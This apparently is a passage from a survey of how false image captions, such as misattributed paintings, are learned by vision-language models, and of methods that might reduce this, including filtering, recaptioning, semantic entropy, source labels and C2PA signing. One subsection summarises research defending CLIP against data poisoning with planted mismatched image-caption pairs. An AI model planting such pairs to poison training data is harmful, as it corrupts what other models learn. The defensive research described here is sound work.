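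Models also rarely decline to answer. *Pothen* and the Tow Center's test both found definite answers where doubt would have been more appropriate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) turned answerable questions about pictures into unanswerable ones and tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 samples. With ordinary instructions the models rarely abstained, and simple rules based on confidence did better. The models abstained when the picture or text they needed was missing, but tried to reconcile evidence that was poor or contradictory.

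Abstaining when evidence is missing would do little to prevent an error inherited from a false caption, because the caption served as evidence during training. A question about a miscaptioned portrait would therefore seem answerable to the model.

### Answers from memory

A picture sometimes contradicts the answer a model learned in training. To test whether models follow the picture or the learned answer, Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

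All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the expected wrong answer, such as three stripes. That average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Their average on the other six kinds of picture was 11.4 per cent.

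The models' image encoders had mostly captured the change. In a separate analysis of the leg-counting pictures, a simple program could get the right count from the encoders' numerical output 95.26 per cent of the time. The error therefore seems to arise later, when the language model produces the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points, perhaps because less of the picture then matched the familiar subject. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped.

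*CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) found a smaller but similar effect in 16 models. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones, while people's accuracy fell from 98.9 to 97.5 per cent.

These results suggest that a model could repeat a false name it remembers even for a painting with a legible signature, such as one of the many that Wautier signed. But the experiments used facts that a model has learned from a huge number of examples, like the number of legs on a puma. The picture should more easily override a false caption that has only a dozen copies.

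### Larger, slower and more cautious models

Some models have the opposite problem and are too doubtful, like GPT-4.1-mini in Fu and colleagues' test of attributions. A model that doubts every caption also can't help identify the false ones.

Tests of abstention therefore need to penalise both answering unanswerable questions and refusing answerable ones. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a test that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. The model gets credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second, so a model that always answers or always refuses scores zero. The unanswerable questions also mustn't be too easy to spot. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that one test made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a program could identify over 99 per cent of them without reading the question.

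The evidence is mixed on whether larger models judge their own answers better. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, a form of control that small models may lack. On medical images, however, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident and that larger size did not fix this. Vo, Dang and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

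Longer reasoning has mixed effects too. In the same study, models that reasoned for longer gave fewer answers from memory, but on a subset of the questions their accuracy peaked at about 40 per cent and then declined. The longer o4-mini spent using tools to crop and zoom in on the picture, the more they helped, but it used them for only 29.66 per cent of questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning made a model's wrong answers more consistent, and cites earlier work in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

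Better calibration could even make a model more confident in an inherited error. If every source in the training data gives the same false name, a model whose confidence accurately reflects those sources will give that name a higher probability than a badly calibrated model will.

### Asking again

Repeating a question can expose a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) turns this into a measurement. It collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

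entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. The paper limits its method to errors that vary at random, and explicitly separates these from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data.

The caption example shows why the method cannot cover both. The table applies to a model that has learned the captions perfectly and is sampled at a temperature of 1.

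| Names in the captions | Entropy | Chance that five answers all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ten names, equally common | 2.30 | 0.01% |
| 14 false, 4 true | 0.53 | 29% |
| 4 false, 14 true | 0.53 | 29% |
| 18 false | 0 | 100% |
| 18 true | 0 | 100% |

Sampling can reveal that the sources disagree, which gives the user a reason to look further. But the samples don't show which name is wrong, because 14 false captions and four true ones produce the same pattern as 14 true and four false. When all the captions give the same name, so do the samples, and the user can't tell from them whether that name is false.

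Experiments on text questions confirm that models repeat many of their errors consistently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes one in which researchers drew 15 answers to each question. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 88 per cent of the time when the wrong answers varied, but only 46 per cent of the time when all 15 gave the same wrong answer. The second figure follows largely from the definition, since answers that always agree have the lowest possible entropy. The frequency of such errors matters more, and in the same experiment they were no rarer, and sometimes more common, in larger models. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the difficult science questions for which more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed.

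Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check also missed many errors. The model still answered between 9 and 20 per cent of all questions wrongly, because it had judged its two answers consistent. Some of those errors may have come from false sources, but the researchers did not investigate the causes.

Asking the model for its confidence works no better. If it gives a stock figure, as Qwen2-VL did, the figure will be about the same for true and false names. If the figure instead accurately reflects the model's probabilities, it will be highest for names the captions agree on, including false ones.

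Consulting a second model catches random guesses better than errors learned from a shared caption, since two models are unlikely to invent the same name. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred in models from different companies. Two models trained on copies of Sparrow's caption could both name Gentileschi, with that caption as their only source.

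## Filtering and rewriting captions

Developers can delete bad captions before training or have a model write replacements. They routinely do both with web data, mostly to remove captions that don't match their images.

### Filtering by alignment score

An alignment-score filter uses the two encoders of a contrastively trained model such as CLIP. They turn the picture and the caption into lists of numbers, a and b, and the program calculates the lists' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

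score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. If the encoders produced only two numbers per input and encoded a portrait as (3, 4), a caption encoded as (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, and one encoded as (4, −3) would score 0. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, and even good captions often score only about 0.3.

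Finally, the program drops every pair below a threshold, such as the 0.28 that LAION used for English captions, or keeps a fixed share of the pairs with the highest scores. With invented scores for the Spencer portrait, a threshold of 0.28 might work like this:

| Caption | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Truck" | 0.11 | Dropped |
| "Self-portrait by Michaelina Wautier" | 0.27 | Dropped |
| "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" | 0.30 | Kept |

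The filter works as intended on "truck". The other two captions get most of their score from "self-portrait", which is correct in both, so the name makes only a small difference. Which name scores higher depends on the scoring model's training. If most of its training captions for this portrait named Gentileschi, it will probably score her name higher than Wautier's, although contrastive training also lowers the scores of names that are common in other images' captions.

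A filter like this can make a training set worse. In the earlier example of 14 false captions and four true ones, dropping two true captions would raise the false name's probability from 78 to 88 per cent.

### Checking a caption against a description

Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues criticise alignment scores on similar grounds in *Sieve*. The CLIP model that developers most often use for filtering learned from 400 million noisy image-text pairs, so it can give high scores to the kinds of bad caption it trained on and low scores to kinds of good caption that were rare in its training data.

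Their alternative is to have a captioning model write several descriptions of each picture. The program removes phrases such as "a photo of", which would make any two captions look alike, and a small language model measures how similar each description is to the alt text. The highest similarity becomes the score. They give four examples:

| Picture | Alt text | CLIP score | Sieve score |
|---|---|---|---|
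| Indoor swimming pool | "A view of the interior pool" | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| The Sphinx and pyramids | "The Great Sphinx of Giza" | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Living room | "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Construction site | News of a road closure in Pennsylvania | 0.31 | 0.21 |

A CLIP threshold of 0.28 would drop the two good captions and keep the two bad ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their method on DataComp, a benchmark in which every entrant trains the same model on a different selection from a shared pool. They averaged the two scores and kept the top 20 per cent of pairs. This raised average performance on 38 tasks above that of CLIP scores alone, by 2.6 percentage points with a pool of 128 million pairs and by 1.7 points with 1.28 billion.

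"Bad" here means the text does not describe what is visible. The living room may well be in Kaikoura, which would make the alt text accurate about the location. Sieve would still discard it, because the generated caption describes only a large window and a couch.

The same could happen to painters' names. The captioning model's training data included Conceptual Captions and CC12M, whose creators had removed people's names, so the model would probably describe the Spencer portrait as a woman at an easel. "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" and "Self-portrait by Michaelina Wautier" would then get similar scores. This could reduce the familiar name's advantage, but it would not show which name is false. A caption with only a name and a date could fail whichever name it gave.

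The captioning model in Sieve came from an earlier project that combined filtering with rewriting. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 14 million pictures, then used a smaller set of human-written captions to make two specialised copies of it. One copy wrote a new caption for each web picture. The other classified whether the web text and the new caption each matched the picture, and removed any text it classified as a mismatch. Li and colleagues then trained a new model on the remaining captions and the human-written ones.

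On one standard test, the new model chose the right caption for a picture 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a model trained on the original web text. Using either the captioner or the filter alone also helped, but less than using both.

One of their examples is a photograph of a castle. The web text dates the castle to 1180 and mentions an older wooden castle on the site. The machine's caption, "a large building with a lot of windows on it", gives no date and so can't be wrong about it.

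Li and colleagues also tested a captioner and filter that shared most of their parameters. This filter rejected 8 per cent of the captions as noise, compared with 25 per cent when the two were separate, and the final model did slightly worse. The filter probably accepted more of the captioner's mistakes because the two shared parameters. The same problem would arise if a scoring model and the captions it checks both got a painter's name from Sparrow.

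### Models as judges

More recent filters use a vision-language model to grade each pair. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 5,000 image-text pairs from 1 to 10, with an explanation for each. They reviewed the results by hand and trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL 2B, to do the same job. From about 20,000 new pairs, they kept the 3,500 that the small model scored 9 or higher.

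Filtering raised the average CLIP score from 0.298 to 0.313, and the remaining captions were more fluent. Toibazar and colleagues then trained one captioning model on the filtered pairs and another on all 20,000. Gemini rated the caption from the model trained on filtered pairs higher for 297 of 500 test pictures, or 59.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 64 per cent. But Gemini had also supplied the scores that trained the filter, so the test partly measures whether the filter learned to match Gemini's ratings.

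The experiment could not have shown an effect on the attribution of paintings, because all 20,000 pairs came from Conceptual Captions and CC12M, which contain few or no people's names.

*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) checks facts more directly, but only those about visible objects. A language model lists the objects mentioned in a caption, and image-recognition programs look for each one. If a caption mentions a red blanket that the programs cannot find, its score falls. The score also rewards captions for covering more of the picture, since very short captions would otherwise be the safest.

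Wysoczańska and colleagues used the score to filter long machine-written captions. Models trained on the best-scoring 20 to 40 percent of the data made fewer false claims about objects, and their descriptions were just as detailed. The language model has instructions to leave out anything not visible in the image, so it would normally drop a maker's name or a date before the check.

### Defences during training

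Some methods keep the captions but pair each one with a different image during training. Researchers designed them to defend against attackers who plant mismatched image-caption pairs.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare small parts of each picture with the individual tokens of each caption. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. In this case, the program spreads the weight of the picture's patches over the caption's tokens, and moving weight between a patch and a token costs less if the two are similar. Leaving out a term that speeds up the calculation, the cost of matching a picture to a caption is

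cost = min Σ T(u, v) × [1 − S(u, v)]

where S(u, v) is the similarity between patch u and token v, and T(u, v) is the amount of weight that moves between them. The program calculates this cost for 10,000 recent captions and trains the picture with the cheapest one instead of its own. A planted caption therefore rarely trains with the picture the attacker chose.

The table gives the share of planted labels that models repeated after training on three datasets. RoCLIP and SAFECLIP are earlier defences that compare whole pictures with whole captions.

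| Training data | No defence | RoCLIP | SAFECLIP | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 68.75% | 43.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Visual Genome | 75% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0% |
| A million pairs from Conceptual Captions | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |

Every figure is a multiple of 6.25 per cent, so each test probably used 16 target pictures. If so, 0 out of 16 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 19 per cent. The defence is still clearly effective, and it did not damage the model's general performance. On the million pairs, average accuracy over ten classification tests rose from 10.4 to 13.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that SAFECLIP, by contrast, can wrongly set aside more than 70 per cent of the clean pairs.

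The attackers in these tests gave each target picture a label chosen at random from 1,000 classes, so most of the planted captions were mismatches. For the Spencer portrait, the best-matching caption in the pool might be "a woman painting at an easel" or the caption of another self-portrait. Training with that caption would break the link between the picture and Gentileschi's name. If the original caption had correctly named Wautier, the replacement would break that link just as easily, and it might name a third painter.

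### Looking for errors in museum records

A model could also check the catalogue records themselves. In *ArtiFact*, Duarte, Ovcharenko and Schelter (2026) built a test of this from 651,045 records with public-domain pictures. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam supplied 53 per cent of them, the Metropolitan Museum 38 per cent and the Art Institute of Chicago 9 per cent.

Curators at the three museums said the most common errors were wrong images, typing errors, and values entered in the wrong field. They did not list misattributions, but they can only report the kinds of error they notice.

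Duarte and colleagues then added errors of seven kinds to 130,209 of the records, a fifth of the total. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of 4,000, with 200 records for each of 19 more specific types of error and 200 with no added error. Recall is the share of errors the model found, and precision is the share of its error reports that were correct. Each range covers the specific types within one kind of error.

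| Kind of error | Example | Records changed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Copper medal listed as silver | 20,484 | 70–99% | 50–71% |
| Culture | Kongo whistle listed as Kuba | 10,780 | 82–100% | 66–81% |
| Date | Jar dated a century too early | 8,992 | 52% | 80% |
| Artist | Print credited to another printmaker | 26,952 | 70–84% | 76–92% |
| Place | Egyptian object placed in Iran | 13,476 | 70–87% | 56–69% |
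| Size | 5.7 cm figure listed as 57 cm | 15,837 | 51–94% | 54–99% |
| Image | Pictures of two similar objects exchanged | 33,688 | 80–100% | 68–90% |

Gemini did best on errors that clash with the picture or with common sense, such as an object ten times too large. Its recall was 92 per cent when the wrong artist was chosen at random, but recall fell to 76 per cent and precision to 70 per cent when the wrong artist came from the same era. Of these tests, same-era swaps most resemble a case like Wautier and Gentileschi.

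These are good results for a subtle task, but Gemini reported errors in 43 per cent of the unaltered records. These false alarms had little effect on the precision figures because only 200 of the 4,000 test records were unaltered. They would matter much more in a real catalogue, where most records are presumably right.

Suppose a museum has 10,000 records, and 2 per cent of them name the wrong artist. Gemini flags 76 per cent of those 200, or 152. It also flags 43 per cent of the 9,800 correct records, or 4,214. Of the 4,366 flags, only 152, about 3.5 per cent, are correct. A curator would have to check nearly 29 flagged records, on average, to find one wrong artist, and Gemini would still miss 48 of the 200 misattributions.

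In general, if m is the share of misattributed records, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of useful flags is

mr / [mr + (1 − m)f]

With m at 2 per cent and r at 76 per cent, the false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

| Correct records flagged | Flags in 10,000 records | Flags that point to a misattribution |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 4,366 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1,132 | 13.4% |
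| 5% | 642 | 23.7% |
| 1% | 250 | 60.8% |

The 2 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for museum paintings. The calculation also assumes that every misattribution resembles a same-era swap, that the records have no other errors, and that the curator checks every flag, whatever the error. Checking only flags about the artist would give fewer false alarms, but Duarte and colleagues do not report how many of the 43 per cent concerned the artist. Because the 43 per cent comes from 200 records, its 95 per cent interval is about 36 to 50 per cent, so between 3.0 and 4.1 per cent of flags would be useful. Some of the false alarms may be real errors, because "clean" meant only that the researchers had not altered the museum's record.

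False alarms matter less to someone building a training set, who can delete flagged records without checking them. In the same example, deletion would leave 5,634 records, 48 of them misattributed, and lower the error rate from 2 to 0.9 per cent. Removing 44 per cent of the records is a large loss, but LAION discarded about 90 per cent of its candidates.

Real misattributions are probably harder to find than artificial ones. The museums had published their records online before Duarte and colleagues changed them, so Gemini may have learned some of the original names in training and detected that the new ones were different. A misattribution that a museum has published for decades would match what the model learned.

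### Replacing captions with descriptions

Recaptioning writes new captions, so developers don't have to identify which of the old ones are false. In the simplest version, a model describes what is visible and the developer discards the old text. "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" might become "a woman in a dark dress sits at an easel holding a palette". This removes the name whether or not it was correct.

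Developers can keep some of the information in the original alt text by giving it to the model that rewrites the caption. In *VeCLIP*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one model to describe each picture in fewer than 20 words, without access to the alt text. A second model then merged the description with the alt text, under instructions not to add meaning. For a photograph whose alt text was only "112 Lafayette Dr.", the merged caption described a house with a white roof and a porch at 112 Lafayette Dr. Nothing in the process checks the address, so a wrong one would end up in a fluent and otherwise accurate sentence.

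*Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (Lai, Saveris and colleagues, 2024) later compared several kinds of caption on a larger set. Both studies measured how often a contrastive model found the right caption for a picture in MSCOCO, and how often it chose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names for a picture.

| Training captions | Pairs | Right caption | Right class name |
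|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 12 million | 22.6% | 31.1% |
| Description merged with alt text | 12 million | 46.8% | 21.0% |
| Merged captions and alt text, mixed | 12 million | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Alt text | 300 million | 54.2% | 65.7% |
| Short description | 300 million | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| Longer description | 300 million | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Longer description merged with alt text | 300 million | 54.8% | 39.0% |
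| Short descriptions and alt text, mixed | 300 million | 66.7% | 66.6% |

With 300 million pairs, replacing alt text with short descriptions made the model slightly better at matching pictures with captions but much worse at classifying them. Mixing the two kinds of caption worked better on both tests than either kind alone. The best mixture had about 40 to 50 per cent alt text.

The 2024 study also counted the different people, places and things mentioned in captions for 17,500 pictures, and alt text had the most. This fits the idea that models learn fewer names from descriptions, but it may not explain the whole drop, because ImageNet tests use short phrases such as "a photo of a goldfinch", which look more like alt text than like a long description.

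Another result suggests that the models trained on descriptions could still tell the classes apart. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each image encoder's output, using labelled ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was 75.7 per cent for the model trained on longer descriptions and 78.3 per cent for the one trained on alt text. The first model had learned most of the visual differences, and its main weakness was in connecting them to the class names.

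*VeCLIP* includes one test that is closer to identifying people. The model had to find other photographs of the same film actor among 12,000 pictures. With 200 million training pairs, mixing in the merged captions lowered the score from 56.5 to 48.5, although it raised the average over all six kinds of picture in the test. The score for landmarks hardly changed. With only 12 million pairs, the mixture did not lower the score for faces, perhaps because the model had not yet learned many faces from alt text.

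Mixing old and new captions would do little to correct a false attribution. If the Spencer portrait's 18 named captions alternate with descriptions that name nobody, the model trains on names about half as often. But 14 of the 18 named captions are still false, so a generative model that learns them fully will give the false name the same 78 per cent probability. Mixing would mainly help with false names so rare that halving their number keeps the model from learning them.

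Developers may drop alt text altogether for vision-language models that answer questions. In the 2024 study, a version of Apple's MM1 with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 58.7 on a group of standard tests when trained only on detailed descriptions, and 57.6 when trained only on alt text. The tests cover skills such as reading text in pictures and answering questions about visible objects, so the average could rise while the model's knowledge of painters fell.

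### New names in new captions

A captioning model can also add names that nobody gave it. Meyer and colleagues captioned PD12M with Florence-2, a Microsoft model, instead of using the collections' own descriptions. They cited quality and privacy, since a model can memorise personal details from its training text.

They expected the captioning model, Florence-2, to misattribute some images, such as by adding a living artist's name to an old painting in a similar style. An image generator trained on those captions could then imitate the living artist without having trained on any of the artist's pictures. They therefore removed recent artists' names from the captions, but they did not report how often Florence-2 had added a wrong name.

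CogDogBlog (2024) found a wrong species name in one of PD12M's captions. A photographer had posted a picture of a cactus to iNaturalist as *Coryphantha macromeris*, the nipple beehive cactus. The machine-generated caption called it a "pink and yellow hedgehog cactus", added the scientific name of a hedgehog cactus, and placed it in the Sonoran Desert. Alan Levine, who writes the blog, knows hedgehog cacti well and saw at once that this wasn't one. Recaptioning had replaced a correct name with a plausible wrong one. A single case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that generated descriptions can contain names and misattributions.

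A captioning model can do much better when it chooses from a short list and has verified examples. In *VIVECaption*, Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) captioned frames from *Sprite Fright*, an animated film with seven main characters. One model used a reference picture of each character to look for them in each frame, then passed their names to a second model that wrote the caption. Without further training, the first model often confused the characters.

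Ananth and colleagues labelled 310 frames by hand, trained the first model on 80 per cent of them, and tested it on the rest. They counted any character the model missed or misnamed as a mistake.

| Size of the model (parameters) | Mistakes per frame before | Mistakes per frame after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.05 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Captions for 300 other frames improved too. With the 7-billion-parameter model, their average score, assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 6.36 to 7.35 out of 10.

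The test was easy in some respects. All the frames came from one film, so the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures, and every possible answer was on the list. An archive with many photographs of a few well-documented people could try the same approach, but it would need to check its labels carefully. If the American Academy had used its misidentified portrait as the reference picture for Louis Agassiz, the model could have given his name to other pictures of the same unknown man.

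### Machine-written records in archives

Archives have strong reasons to let models write their records. In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research which found that institutions had not processed 70 to 80 per cent of their collections. They tested what a small archive could get from a free chatbot without expert help. They gave ChatGPT 4o a set of 140 scanned items from the history collection of 4-H, an American youth organisation, and asked for catalogue records in informal language.

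About 70 per cent of the entries in ChatGPT's records were accurate. If each record had ten entries and errors were random, only about 3 per cent of records would be entirely accurate. Most records were substantially complete, but many were vague, and ChatGPT filled in the same field inconsistently across records. Wise and colleagues consider the records useful as rough drafts that need a lot of human correction.

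The 70 per cent is well above the 36 to 50 per cent that models scored on museum objects in *Pothen*. The two studies used different fields and different marking rules, but the material probably also matters. Many of the 4-H items were documents, which often have a title, date or author's name printed on them, while a photograph of a bowl usually has none of these.

Wise and colleagues review earlier tests of machine-written records, which had mixed results. In a 2023 test on one book, only the title and author were reliably right. Another test that year, on six items, was more positive, but the researchers still recommended that cataloguers review every record. In a 2025 user study, people preferred records that a model had written or helped to write because they were more specific and gave more context. However, the extra detail is useful only if it is true, and readers usually can't tell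 whether it is.

Once an archive publishes such a record, its errors can enter new training sets. Suppose a model learned Gentileschi's name from a blog, and an archive accepts that name for its own print of the Spencer portrait and publishes it online. A developer who prefers copies from museums and archives when removing duplicates, as Meyer and colleagues do, could then choose the false caption over a correct one from elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

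### Which errors each method reduces

The methods differ most in how they treat names. The table gives measured results for mismatches but only inferences about false names, except in the last row, where Duarte and colleagues measured both.

| Method | Mismatches | False names | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by alignment score | Removes many | Keeps most | Keeps most, but may lose unfamiliar ones |
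| Comparing alt text with a description | Removes more | Keeps those in otherwise descriptive captions | Loses captions that give only a name or place |
| Training with the closest caption | Breaks most planted links | Breaks many links | Breaks many links |
| Replacing captions with descriptions | Removes nearly all | Removes most, but may add new ones | Removes most |
| Merging or mixing in the old caption | Reduces their effect | Keeps them | Keeps them |
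| Having a model check museum records | Finds 68–90% of exchanged images | Finds 76% of artificial same-era swaps | Flags 43% of unaltered records |

No published study appears to have measured how any of these methods affects how often a trained model misattributes pictures. *VIVECaption* counted wrong names in captions but left training an image generator on those captions to future work.

Researchers could test a filter without training a model. They could collect web captions for paintings that experts have reattributed, run the filter, and count how many captions with the old artist's name and how many with the current one remain. Suppose they start with 1,000 captions that give the old name and 400 that give the current one, and the filter keeps 300 and 80 respectively. The share with the old name would rise from 71 to 79 per cent, even if the average alignment score improved.

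## Source labels, file credentials and corrected records

Filters and captioning models work from the picture and the caption's wording, which usually can't show whether Gentileschi or Wautier painted the Spencer portrait. Knowing where a caption came from may help more. A curator who has compared a canvas with an old inventory is more likely to be right about the painter than a poster seller who wants a famous name. A provenance signal is information about where a picture or caption came from and who vouches for it. Developers can add these signals to training data, and museums can put them in image files or catalogue records, where an assistant may be able to look them up.

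### Labelling training data by source

In text training, the simplest source label is a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document, so the model learns to predict the document given its source. With captions, it could learn that one website gives Wautier's name for a picture and another gives Gentileschi's. A user could then ask for the museum's version by putting the museum's domain before the question.

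LAION-5B would allow only a crude version of this, because it lists each picture's address but not the address of the page where the alt text appeared. If a blog displays a picture directly from a museum's server, the blogger's text would get the museum's label.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of labelled web text. They left out the labels for the last 10 per cent of training so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of unlabelled text. A model trained on unlabelled text needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

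Grouping similar documents seems to be enough to produce the improvement, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned which websites are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7. Labels that gave a document's topic instead of its source worked about as well (56.6). The model may also have learned to make more use of some groups than others.

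A label can still change the answers. On one set of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 54.7 per cent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 per cent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how labels help a model learn uncommon facts. One eighth of their training text consisted of useful biographies of invented people, whose facts the model saw 100 times each. The rest consisted of "junk" biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in the text. Adding the junk reduced the number of useful facts the model stored by as much as a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, although nothing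 in the data explained the token.

But all the biographies were fictional, so "useful" here meant repeated. A source label on a museum's captions could help a model remember obscure paintings, but it would also help the model remember the museum's mistakes.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the problem of unreliable captions. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

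The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags but no questions, so only the tag indicated which definitions to rely on. When tested on the new aliases, the model followed definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. A small image-recognition model trained on handwritten digits showed the same effect.

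In another version, 95 per cent of the definitions with the first tag were true, and 95 per cent of those with the second were false. The model learned the first tag's false definitions better than the second tag's true ones. If captions work the same way, a model could learn a respected museum's mistake rather than a correction on an unreliable blog.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained. The researchers also note that all their datasets were toy examples.

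Labels might also let a model cite the source of a name it learned. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 documents of invented facts a unique identifier. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

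When the training text repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly. For those answers, its first choice of identifier was correct 47.3 per cent of the time. The repetition made the training text about 80 per cent longer. Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, worked poorly unless the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

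A citation to Sparrow's 1905 book would give a user good reason to check the name. But each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document. A model that had learned a caption from a dozen websites might cite any of them, and the user could mistake a copy for independent evidence.

Other text experiments suggest that labels have limited benefits. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance with long prompts but not with short ones, because a model trained with labels was worse at working out the context from a few words. "Who painted this?" is a short prompt, although the picture adds information. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training, and that combining a web address with a quality score gave no further benefit.

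A few experiments have used labels with images, but the labels describe something other than reliability. *Prefix Conditioning Unifies Language and Label Supervision* (2022) trained a contrastive model on web captions from CC12M and class names from a large version of ImageNet, with a token marking each text as one or the other. The token raised average accuracy on 11 other image sets from 49.5 to 57.8 per cent. In *Meta-CLIP* (2026), Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues used scanner settings when training a model on medical scans and reports, which raised a measure of diagnostic accuracy by 1.41 points. No published experiment appears to have labelled captions by the reliability of their sources and then counted how often the model gave wrong names.

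### Captions and signatures in the image file

An image file can contain its own caption. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, defines fields including a description, a creator and a credit line. These fields can remain in the file when someone copies it, but anyone with suitable software can change them.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that makes such changes detectable. Software writes a manifest, a list of statements about the picture's origin and edits, and links it to the file with a digital fingerprint. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the signer. Anyone can check whether the manifest still matches the signature and the file still matches the fingerprint.

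According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that a checker can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to certain parts of the file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a valid signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or prove that the scene in the picture is real.

A museum can sign a false attribution, and the signature will be valid. If the museum later corrects the name and signs a new file, the old file will still pass the signature check because nobody has altered it. The signatures would at least show that both names came from the museum, and a trustworthy date on each would show which was newer.

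A camera's signature is even weaker evidence of attribution. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution signs still photographs as the camera takes them and can check that the subject was a three-dimensional object, not an image on a screen. In 1905 such a system might have proved that Sparrow's picture was a genuine photograph of a canvas, but not that Gentileschi had painted it.

Signed pictures were still rare in 2026. By 1 July, IPTC's crawler had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent, up from 0.09 per cent in May, according to the organisation's *C2PA content credentials*. Some of the other images may have had a manifest and lost it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture remove manifests, but gives no rate.

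Some platforms don't read every manifest that survives. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a test in which Pinterest recognised the information in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. The test covered labels for AI-generated pictures, but the same problem could affect a museum's signed caption.

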